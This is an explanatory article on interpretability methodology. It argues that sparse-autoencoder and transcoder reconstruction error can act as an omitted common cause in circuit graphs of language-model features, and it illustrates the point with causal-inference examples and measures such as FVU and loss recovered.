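# Reconstruction error as an omitted variable in circuit graphs of neural networks

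## Dictionaries, circuit graphs and the assumption that no common cause is missing

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. One of its main products is the circuit graph, a diagram whose nodes represent pieces of the network's internal state and whose arrows show how those pieces influence one another to produce an output. In many circuit graphs, the nodes come from a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions that describes the internal state as a sum of a few parts that a person can interpret. This description is almost never complete. The part it leaves out, called the reconstruction error or, by some researchers, dark matter, remains in the network and can affect what the network computes afterwards.

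People usually read a circuit graph causally, as showing which features will change if you change a given one. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out when a graph supports such a reading, and one standard condition is that the graph omits no common cause of its variables. A graph made only of features omits the reconstruction error.

### From activations to features

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, which is therefore a running sum that later layers can use. An activation is the set of numbers at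 one place in the network on one input.

Activations can be hard to interpret one coordinate at a time, because a single coordinate may respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a common explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more features than the activation has dimensions, so the features must lie along overlapping directions.

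A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions from unlabeled activations. Given an activation $x$, its encoder computes a long list of numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. So

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset (ignored from here on, since it never varies) and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the original activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction of it. A feature is one direction $d_i$ together with its activation $a_i$ on the given input. Shi and colleagues prefer the word "latent", to keep open whether these learned units match the variables that the network itself uses. "Feature" is the more common word, but the caution behind "latent" is a good one.

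The equation holds however good or bad the dictionary is, because $e$ is whatever the sum misses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this fact to insert 26 SAEs, with 425,984 features in total, into a running model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. There is one SAE after each layer, and adding $e$ back at each layer leaves the stream unchanged.

The error arises mostly because sparsity makes the reconstruction less accurate. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the training objective as the squared length of $e$ plus a term that penalizes having many active features. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. One common penalty grows with the size of the $a_i$, so shrinking the activations can lower the objective even when it increases the error. Part of a feature that the dictionary has found may therefore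 remain in $e$.

Two numbers summarize the trade. $L_0$ is the average number of features active at once. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the variance of the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

It makes little sense to quote a dictionary's reconstruction error without the number of features it may use at once, since using more features makes reconstruction easier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

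A low FVU is only partly reassuring, because it measures how much the error varies, not how much it affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, although swapping in values from other inputs along that direction, after the first token, barely changed the model's output. Since variance can be a poor guide to effect, even an error with a small share of the variance could matter a good deal.

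### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the network's state at one point, but a circuit graph also has to show how one state turns into the next. Between two layers, the path runs through an MLP. Because the MLP is nonlinear, how strongly a feature before it affects a feature after it depends on the input and must be recomputed each time.

Transcoders make this easier by changing the target. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and reconstructs the MLP's *output*, again as a sparse sum of learned directions. It imitates the MLP where an SAE would describe the activation. Suppose feature $i$ of one transcoder writes along direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ of a transcoder in a later layer reads the stream along direction $u_j$. If $j$ is active, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ through the residual stream is

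$$a_i \,(d_i \cdot u_j).$$

The first factor changes with the input, but the second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so one needs to calculate it only once.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder matches the MLP it imitates. A bound on the mismatch does not carry over into the calculated contributions. The calculation also treats the attention patterns as constants, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another.

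A cross-layer transcoder extends the same idea across layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. This is meant to reduce duplication. A direction that one layer writes into the residual stream stays there until something cancels it, so separate dictionaries at each layer may learn it repeatedly. Shi and colleagues relay one example in which cross-layer features at the first layer replaced a chain of seven steps.

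Reconstruction error means slightly different things for these dictionaries. For an SAE, it is the part of an activation that the features do not describe. For either kind of transcoder, it is the true output of an MLP minus the reconstructed output, so it is a missing piece of the computation.

### What a circuit graph asserts

Marks and colleagues give a concrete recipe for building a circuit graph. They choose a behavior and a number $m$ that measures it. For the choice between "is" and "are", $m$ can be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They then take a pair of inputs that differ in the relevant respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each feature they ask how far $m$ would move if the model ran on the first input but the feature took the value it has on the second:

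$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the value from outside instead of letting the model compute it. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so the method estimates most of these effects from gradients and keeps the features whose estimated effect passes a threshold. It treats the connections between features in a similar way. Features that take the same value on both inputs get a score of zero and are dropped. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* this leaves roughly 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features with a nonzero score on any one example.

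A node in the finished graph means that this feature, at this token, matters to the behavior. An edge from $i$ to $j$ means that changing $i$ would change $j$ by a route that does not run through the other nodes, though methods differ on exactly what an edge means. A missing edge is also a claim. Under the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an ordinary directed graph with no special marks means that there are no further direct causal relations among its variables, and that no omitted variable is a common cause of any two of them. Someone who draws only features and arrows therefore also makes the second claim, perhaps without meaning to.

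### Structural equations and interventions

The formal tools for such assertions are older than neural network interpretability, and a gas grill is enough to introduce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy models one with three structural equations, each of which gives a variable as a function of its direct causes:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

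With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame burns at 1 regardless of the gas level. This is an intervention on the flame. To represent it, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because an intervention has effects only in the direction of the arrows.

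Flame is also a mediator here, a variable on the path by which one variable (the gas level) affects another (the meat).

A transformer is also a system of structural equations. Its equations are known exactly, and a researcher can overwrite almost any number in it, which an epidemiologist cannot do to a population. The difficulty is that these equations relate activations to one another and have to be translated into a circuit graph of features.

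### The causal Markov condition and causal sufficiency

When variables vary across a population, a causal graph also has statistical consequences. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of every variable that is not its direct or indirect effect. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines illustrate this with chicken pox in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. A child catches the virus at daycare and later breaks out in a rash. Once she is infected, whether she gets the rash does not depend on where she caught the virus, so the infection, as the direct cause, screens off the more remote cause, her exposure at daycare.

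They assume this condition only for sets of variables that meet a requirement they call causal sufficiency. A set of variables $V$ is causally sufficient for a population when it contains every common cause of two or more of its members, apart from causes that take the same value throughout the population. Many methods for learning graphs from data rely on this requirement. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, lists it among the assumptions behind the PC algorithm, the classic method of this kind.

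*Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) illustrates what goes wrong when a common cause is missing. It considers people who drink a glass or two of red wine a day and have fewer heart attacks than others. Suppose the wine has no effect. Well-off people are more likely to drink moderately, and they also have other habits that protect the heart. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the population is well off, and 60% of the well-off drink moderately, compared with 20% of the rest. The heart attack rate is 5% among the well-off and 10% among the rest, whether or not they drink wine.

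Three quarters of the drinkers are then well off, and their heart attack rate is 6.25%. Only a third of the non-drinkers are well off, and their rate is 8.33%. An analyst who has recorded wine and heart attacks but not wealth sees a real and stable association and, having no other variable to explain it, draws an edge from wine to heart attacks. The edge is false. If a public campaign got everybody to drink moderately, the analyst would predict a rate of 6.25%, but the actual rate would stay at 7.5%. Adding wealth to the graph removes the edge, because within each wealth group drinkers and non-drinkers have the same heart attack rate.

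Wealth is a confounder in this example, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them covary beyond any effect of one on the other. Spirtes points out that an insurance company can still use the association if it only wants to predict heart attacks. But the edge is unreliable for predicting what an intervention would do, and such predictions are the main reason for wanting a circuit graph.

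### Sufficient relative to what?

Causal sufficiency is a property of the chosen set of variables, not of the system itself. Whether a cause is direct or indirect also depends on that choice. Striking a match is a direct cause of its lighting, but it becomes an indirect cause if the sulfur's temperature is added as a variable, because striking raises the temperature, which lights the match.

The match example also shows that some omissions are fairly harmless. Leaving out a mediator makes a graph coarser, because an arrow that looks direct hides an intermediate step, but "striking causes lighting" remains true. Leaving out a common cause, however, can put an arrow where there is no causal influence. The definition in Spirtes lets us test one candidate at a time. We add a variable $C$ from outside the set and check whether it is a direct cause of more than one of the others. If it is, the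 original set was not sufficient.

Choosing a dictionary for a network means choosing the graph's variables. If the graph kept the whole activation $x$ at every token of some layer, nothing upstream could be a hidden common cause of two later variables, because later layers depend on earlier computation only through these activations. Replacing each $x$ with its feature activations and dropping $e$ can leave out a common cause. The size and content of what is left out depend on the dictionary, even for the same network. The inputs also matter, since they are the population. An error that took the same value on every input under study would fall under the exception in the definition and would not violate sufficiency.

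### Two senses of "error term"

One possible reply is that causal models have always had error terms, and nobody thinks them fatal. A structural equation in statistics usually has the form

$$X_j = f_j(\text{parents of } X_j,\; U_j),$$

where $U_j$ stands for everything else that affects $X_j$. As Spirtes and colleagues note, people often interpret these terms as omitted causes. So a respectable causal graph may omit a great many causes. Why should one more be a problem?

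In the linear models that Spirtes and colleagues define, an error variable $U_j$ has no causes within the model, affects exactly one variable, and is uncorrelated with every other variable that has no causes in the model. It only adds noise to the variable it affects. Ni describes an acyclic graph with mutually independent error terms as the standard causally sufficient model, and warns that leaving out confounders can make the terms dependent. Spirtes and colleagues say that one should expect the graph to be incomplete when the error terms are dependent.

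Marks and colleagues call $e$ the "SAE error term". The name is natural enough, but it invites confusion, because nothing in the definition of $e$ secures any of those conditions. Take two features $j$ and $k$ in a later layer whose encoders read the stream along directions $u_j$ and $u_k$. Leaving aside normalization and whatever the layers in between have added, the part of $j$'s input that comes from the activation $x$ is

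$$u_j \cdot x = \sum_i a_i \,(u_j \cdot d_i) + u_j \cdot e.$$

This has just the shape of a linear structural equation, with $u_j \cdot e$ in the place of $U_j$. The equation for $k$ has $u_k \cdot e$ in the same place. The vector $e$ is the same in both, and the covariance of the two terms is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_j \cdot e,\; u_k \cdot e) = u_j^{\top} \Sigma_e\, u_k,$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of $e$ over the inputs under study. It is zero only if the two features happen to pick up uncorrelated parts of the error. An ordinary SAE's training objective contains the size of $e$ and the sparsity of the $a_i$, and neither pushes this quantity toward zero. When it isn't zero, $j$ and $k$ covary for a reason that no feature in the graph supplies, much like wine and heart attacks.

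The error $e$ and the feature activations $a_i$ are both functions of $x$, so they have a common cause. Engels and colleagues tested how well linear functions of the activation predict the error, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the dictionary, a linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a linear probe predicted 70–95% of the variance in its squared length. These results suggest that $e$ is not just random noise, but they are limited evidence of confounding. An error that is predictable from the whole activation need not correlate with any particular feature in a particular graph, and where the linear map predicts only 15% of the variance, most of the error vector has no linear relation to the activation.

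The definitions allow two different situations. If the later features in a graph pick up little of $e$, or pick up unrelated parts of it, then $e$ behaves much like a statistical error term and the graph is a little noisy. If several of them depend on the same part of $e$, it is a hidden common cause, and some of the edges may be as false as the one from wine to heart attacks. Some methods put the error back into the graph as an error node, which allows for the possibility that it may matter but doesn't identify what is in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as an open question when a causal graph of features approximates the computation that a transformer performs. Much of the answer depends on whether the reconstruction error is harmless noise or a variable that the graph needed.

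## Which causal claims reconstruction error can distort

Whether a graph can leave out reconstruction error depends on the claim it is used to support. An edge from feature A to feature B may mean that their activations rise and fall together, that the output direction of one aligns with the input direction of the other, that a gradient suggests an influence, or that B changed when someone changed A. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn that these meanings are not interchangeable and want researchers to state how they constructed each edge.

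Omitting reconstruction error can invalidate one kind of causal claim while leaving another exactly right, so three kinds need to be distinguished. An association claim treats a pattern in recorded activations as a sign of influence, for example that A drives B because B tends to be high when A is high. A total-effect claim gives the change in B, through all routes, when someone sets A to a new value. A path claim also specifies the routes. People often use a single picture to make all three.

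### An error between two features

Suppose S is a feature early in a network, perhaps one that responds to plural subjects. A is a feature in a middle layer, and B is a later feature that favors plural verbs. E is the part of the middle layer's reconstruction error that B's encoder reads. To keep everything linear, we measure each as a deviation from its average and ignore thresholds. With invented numbers, let

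$$A = S + n_A,\qquad E = 0.5\,S + n_E,\qquad B = A + 0.8\,E,$$

where S has variance 1, and $n_A$ and $n_E$ are independent noise terms, also of variance 1, that stand for everything else in the prompt. S therefore reaches B by two routes, one through a feature and one through the error.

An analyst who has recorded only A and B might fit a regression line. The variance of A is 2, and the covariance of A and E is 0.5, because both contain S. So the slope is

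$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \frac{2 + 0.8\times 0.5}{2} = 1.2.$$

But if we intervene to raise A by one unit, B rises by exactly 1.0, because A affects no other term in B's equation. The extra 0.2 in the slope comes from inputs where a high S raised both A and E. S is the confounder, and it biases the slope through E.

Ni gives the general formula. If a hidden variable $H$ enters $X$ with strength $\lambda_X$ and $Y$ with strength $\lambda_Y$, and $X$ affects $Y$ with strength $b$, then the regression slope of $Y$ on $X$ is

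$$b + \lambda_X\lambda_Y\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

while the effect of an intervention on $X$ remains $b$. With S in the role of $H$, this is $1 + 1\times 0.4\times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.2$.

Collecting more data doesn't help. If all the variables are Gaussian, a model with no confounding, in which $B = 1.2\,A$ plus independent noise of variance 0.72, implies the same joint distribution of A and B. The bias can also be negative. If E were $-2.5\,S + n_E$, the slope would be zero, and the analyst would miss an edge whose true effect is 1.0.

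In this example, the analyst can correct the estimate by regressing B on A and S together. The coefficient on A is then 1.0, because A and E no longer vary together among inputs with the same S. So an association claim can hold even when the graph omits the error, provided the graph contains whatever drives both the error and the feature.

### The missing path

The same regression gives S a coefficient of 0.4, which is a real effect through E. When S rises by one unit, A rises by 1.0 and E by 0.5, so B rises by $1.0 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 1.4$. If a graph includes only the edges from S to A and from A to B, each with its correct strength of 1.0, multiplying them gives 1.0 and misses 29% of the effect. Taking the second edge from the raw regression would give 1.2, which matches neither the effect of A on B (1.0) nor that of S on B (1.4).

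Mediation analysis studies the routes by which effects travel. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the indirect effect through a mediator by comparing runs of the network. In the example, we raise S from 0 to 1, then return A to the value it had when S was 0 and see how much of the change in B disappears. B falls from 1.4 to 0.4, so the indirect effect through A is 1.0. If this equaled the total effect, A would completely mediate the influence of S. The paper describes the search for sets of neurons that completely mediate an effect as a central goal of applying mediation analysis to neural networks. A graph that omits E correctly shows that the route through A carries 1.0, and is wrong only if its author means that this is the only route.

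A graph can omit E without causing this mistake. Latent projection is a standard way to remove a variable from a causal graph. As *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) explains, it puts a directed arrow between two remaining variables when a directed path runs from one to the other through omitted variables alone. Here it adds an arrow from S to B with strength 0.4, and the resulting graph of three features is coarse but correct. The mistake arises when someone deletes E without adding that arrow. This is easy to do with edges computed from dictionary weights, since such an edge covers only what the first feature writes directly into the second.

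The measured effect of S on B also depends on whether E can change during the intervention. If we raise S by one unit and let the network recompute everything, B rises by 1.4, but if we hold E at its recorded value, B rises by only 1.0. Both experiments are legitimate, but only the first measures the total effect of S.

Some evidence suggests that real errors behave like E. An AI Safety Camp project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, studied how Gemma-2-2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers replaced the reconstruction error at some points in the residual stream with its value from a prompt that called for the other verb form. This alone shifted the model toward that form. So at least some errors change with the subject and affect which verb form the model favors.

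### One error that feeds two later features

The omitted error can also be a common cause. Let E now have variance 1, and let it feed two later features, J and K, that have no influence on each other:

$$J = E + n_J,\qquad K = E + n_K,$$

with independent noise terms of variance 1. The covariance of J and K is 1 and the variance of J is 2, so the regression slope of K on J is 0.5. Yet if we set J to any value we like, K does not move.

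This is the same mistake as in the example of wine and heart attacks. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that algorithms that learn causal graphs from data can also make it if they assume causal sufficiency. The mistake can be hard to notice in the result. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) identifies a "silent failure" in linear Gaussian networks, in which Bayesian causal discovery gives high confidence to both the false edge and the true edges around it.

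The network's architecture rules out only some false edges. If J and K are in the same layer, neither can affect the other, so an informed reader will reject an edge between them. If K is in a later layer, the false edge runs in the same direction as the computation and looks plausible.

Adjusting for upstream features may not help much either. Suppose E comes from the earlier example, where its variance is 1.25 and S explains a fifth of it. The slope of K on J is then 0.56, and adjusting for S lowers it only to 0.50. Adjustment worked perfectly for A and B because A and E had only S in common, but J and K share E itself, including the four fifths of its variance that S does not explain.

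Researchers could draw this false edge between J and K if they treat features that fire together as parts of one causal chain, or if they run a causal discovery algorithm on recorded feature activations. They will not draw it if they find edges by changing J and checking whether K changes.

### An error as a sign of something further upstream

So far S has accounted for everything A and E share. That is optimistic, because the middle layer's activation determines both, and they may well have other causes in common. Suppose $n_A$ and $n_E$ have a covariance of 0.75, perhaps because both respond to some property of the prompt that no earlier dictionary has captured. The slope of B on A is now 1.5, and adjusting for S raises it to 1.6, even further from the true effect of 1.0.

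The analyst's account of the paths fares worse. The regression on A and S now gives

$$B = 1.6\,A - 0.2\,S + \text{noise}.$$

Read as a causal graph, this assigns 1.6 of the effect of S on B to the path through A and −0.2 to the rest, so S appears to lower B slightly except through A. The true values are 1.0 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to 1.4, so a graph can give the correct total effect and still be badly wrong about how much of it each path carries.

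*Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) states that traditional mediation analysis requires no unobserved confounding between the treatment, the mediator and the outcome, which here are S, A and B. This assumption fails because the unnamed property of the prompt confounds A and B, affecting A directly and B through the error.

In this case the error E suggests that the graph is missing a common cause of A and B, though E is not itself that cause. If A and E remain correlated after a researcher has accounted for every upstream feature in the graph, the graph probably lacks something that drives both. Shrinkage from the sparsity penalty can also correlate them without any separate upstream variable, because it leaves part of a feature in the error. Either way, adding E to the regression in this example restores the coefficient of 1.0 on A.

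### "Nothing in a network is hidden"

An interpretability researcher may think this concern is misplaced, because we can calculate a network's reconstruction error exactly. Missing variables are a serious problem in fields where nobody can observe them. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that infinitely many causal models can explain a given distribution if unknown latent variables are allowed. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies because we can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". Since we can read every activation and set it to any value, the researcher may doubt that anything is hidden.

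The objection is correct for total effects. When we set A ourselves, inputs with a high S no longer have a higher A than other inputs, so the confounding disappears. We then find an effect of 1.0 on B even if we don't know about S or E.

The intervention has to be clean, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues write an edit that preserves the error as

$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ and $z'$ are the feature activations before and after the edit, and $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions. This moves the chosen features and leaves $e$ in place. A cruder edit replaces the whole activation with the decoded features and so removes $e$ as well. Suppose we raise A by one unit on an input where E happens to be 1. The clean edit raises B by 1.0. The crude edit also takes away 0.8, so B rises by only 0.2, and on an input where E is −1 it would rise by 1.8. These mistakes average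 out in the example because it is linear and E has a mean of zero. A real network guarantees neither.

Even a clean edit to a feature's activation may change only part of what the network represents about plurality, with the rest spread over other features or left in the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablating (removing) one of several features that share a concept may understate the concept's role. If setting this feature to zero lowers B by 1.0, the full effect of plurality on B may therefore be larger.

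The objection fails for path claims. Causal sufficiency concerns the variables that the graph contains, and being able to read the error does not add it to the graph. Even a perfectly precise intervention on A cannot show that S also affects B through E. Geiger and colleagues grant that an SAE would translate perfectly between activations and features only if its reconstruction loss were zero, which never happens in practice. The perfect precision they describe applies to activations and does not extend to a graph of features.

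A successful intervention can even identify the wrong causal route. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, based on work by Makelov and colleagues. An activation has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of the second and third. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on one input and (0, 0, 0) on another, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs. The third therefore produces the whole difference in output. Patching the second input's activation with the component of the difference between the two activations along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes it to (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1. The patch reproduces the full change in output without changing the third coordinate, which normally produces it.

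To extend the example to reconstruction error, suppose a dictionary has this direction as its only feature. On the first input, the reconstruction is (1, 1, 0), which leaves an error of (1, −1, 1). The reconstruction alone gives an output of 1, and the error contributes −1 + 1 = 0. The +1 is the whole of the natural route, through the third coordinate, and the −1 cancels the feature's spurious contribution through the second. A small net contribution from the error is therefore weak evidence that the computation runs through the features.

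Even a small reconstruction error is not enough to support a path claim, because a replacement can produce nearly the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a tiny model that outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. In one version, about 5% of the training data consisted of a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized this input and produced all three outputs at once. The original model has no such feature and handles each coordinate separately, but a graph of the transcoder would show each of the three outputs depending on all three inputs. Olah calls these results very preliminary.

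### Stating the assumption

If an experiment can support one claim and leave another open, a paper should state which claim it makes and what that claim assumes. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that mechanistic interpretability papers seldom do this. They borrow the term "identification" from econometrics, where it refers to the conditions under which data determine a causal quantity. In their view, researchers often report a validation score, such as how much of a behavior a circuit preserves or how interpretable its features look, as if it were evidence that those conditions hold.

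For sparse autoencoders, they list four unstated assumptions: that the dictionary recovers the model's own features and not some arbitrary alternative, that these features do not break down into simpler ones, that each feature stands for a single concept, and that the dictionary captures all causally relevant features. Reconstruction error most directly threatens the last assumption, which they call "feature completeness". This assumption is false in the example with S, A, E and B, because E affects B but belongs to no feature.

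Lin and Liu do not test feature completeness, but they cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. Lin and Liu take this as evidence that dictionaries do not recover the model's own features. The result seems at least as relevant to completeness, since whatever the smaller SAE could not express would have ended up in its reconstruction error.

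Their main evidence is an audit of ten papers from four strands of the field: circuit discovery and activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, and probing. They chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling them, and a single coder classified them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state any. No paper offered a test that could have falsified its assumptions, but three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers, including all three on sparse autoencoders, used a validation score as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, and three more did so in part. The remaining two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

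Two people then independently coded a larger set of 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The stricter count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Agreement between the coders was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement) of 0.43 on whether a paper made this substitution and 0.26 on whether it disclosed its assumptions.

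The larger audit adds less evidence than it appears to, because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts do not contain a section on assumptions, so a count of zero out of 30 was nearly certain. The finding that papers lack such sections therefore rests on ten papers and one reader. Lin and Liu say that their position does not depend on how common the practice is, which seems right, because a causal claim needs its assumptions stated even if every other paper states its own.

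### Are interventions enough?

Many researchers would say they don't need such lists because they can test their claims by intervening. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the field's working standard, under which a method counts as faithful if interventions verify that the features it highlights are causally linked to the behavior. It also argues that causal interpretations often cannot be falsified. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behavior, and whether its effect matches the concept and nothing else. The survey also advises researchers to present their features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true one.

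This view has considerable merit, because the purpose of an experiment is to avoid having to list every possible confounder. A researcher who claims only that raising A by one unit raises B by 1.0 on certain prompts, and who has made that edit cleanly, does not need feature completeness, so Lin and Liu's list is too demanding for such a modest claim.

In *Position*, a paper on when interpretability claims generalize, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) agree that interventions can tell a real influence from a confounded one, which observation alone cannot do. But they write that activation patching shows only that changing some set of components shifts the model's behavior on average over the tested prompts. It does not show that these components are *the* mechanism, that the behavior needs them, or that no other components could do the same job. A claim that a component was necessary on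 a particular input must specify what else stays fixed. In a graph of features, that includes the reconstruction error.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often claims are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. For 186 claims in 50 papers, they compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the kind its wording suggests. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, as when a paper reports a patching experiment and then refers to "the circuit". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. But changing "a circuit" to "the circuit" turns a claim about an effect into a claim to have given an exhaustive account, which an omitted error can falsify.

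One method can predict feature activations more accurately than another but predict the model's behavior less accurately, as happened in a patching test in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026).

A better intervention can test whether the route through A is the only one, by raising S while holding A at its old value. In the example, B still rises by 0.4, which exposes the missing path without any assumption about what E contains. Experiments can therefore refute a claim that a graph is complete, but confirming one is harder. A result of zero would cover only the tested prompts and sizes of change, and it could also arise from two omitted routes that cancel, as the two parts of the error did in the three-coordinate example. So an author who claims that a graph is exhaustive is still assuming something about the error, even after much testing.

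A proper statement of the claim can be short. For the graph of S, A and B, an author could write that raising A by one unit raises B by 1.0, and that A carries 1.0 of S's total effect of 1.4 on B, while the remaining 0.4 travels outside the features shown.

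## Measuring reconstruction error and finding out what it contains

Estimating how much of an effect is not carried by the features in a graph requires knowing how large the reconstruction error is, what it contains, and whether later layers use it. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly on general text and seldom on the prompts behind a particular graph. Their results are easy to confuse because, as Shi and colleagues note, papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities.

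### The variance left over

Researchers usually start by measuring the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is not always small. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, so the FVU could have been as high as 35%.

A very low FVU can mislead as well. In many language models a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, and this puts most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and measured the error along this main direction separately from the rest. If the direction carries a share $w$ of the variance, then

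$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. With $w = 0.99$, an SAE that misses 30% of the variance outside the main direction would still have an FVU of about 0.3%. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction. Information such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural probably lies mostly outside that direction, so $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is more relevant to a circuit graph.

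The ratio of $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ to overall FVU varies widely across published dictionaries. It is only 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two widely used open collections of SAEs. The median ratio is 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, though the Qwen Scope figure drops to about 1.03 when the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms are removed. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 rescale each activation before encoding it, and the same dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the normalization and which tokens it covers.

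The main direction can also distort the choice of nodes. In five of the ten models, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. Of the top 50, between 43.5 and 48 on average had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19–27 for a random 50. Their explanation is that several features jointly reconstruct the main direction while their components in other directions cancel. Removing one feature disrupts the cancellation and raises the loss a lot, even though the particular set of features is arbitrary. Selecting nodes by ablation effect could therefore fill a graph with such features.

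### Loss recovered

To find out how reconstruction error affects the model's output, which FVU doesn't measure, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually score the predictions by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability the model gives the actual next token.

Many papers then convert this loss into a percentage called loss recovered. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it as

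$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the reconstruction has a loss of 3, and the model with the activation ablated has a loss of 13. Loss recovered is then $1 - 1/11$, or 91%, even though the reconstruction makes the model much worse. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% on the correct token, and a loss of 3 to only 5%. The percentage is high because the ablated model is such a poor baseline. Zeroing the residual stream in the middle of a network leaves the later layers with almost nothing to predict from, and a loss of 13 is about what one would get by guessing uniformly among a few hundred thousand tokens. A reconstruction that raised the loss by twice as much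 would still score 82%.

The same thing happens with real dictionaries. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary SAE at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. The last layer's SAE had a loss recovered of 94.5%, but inserting it raised the loss by 0.389, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third.

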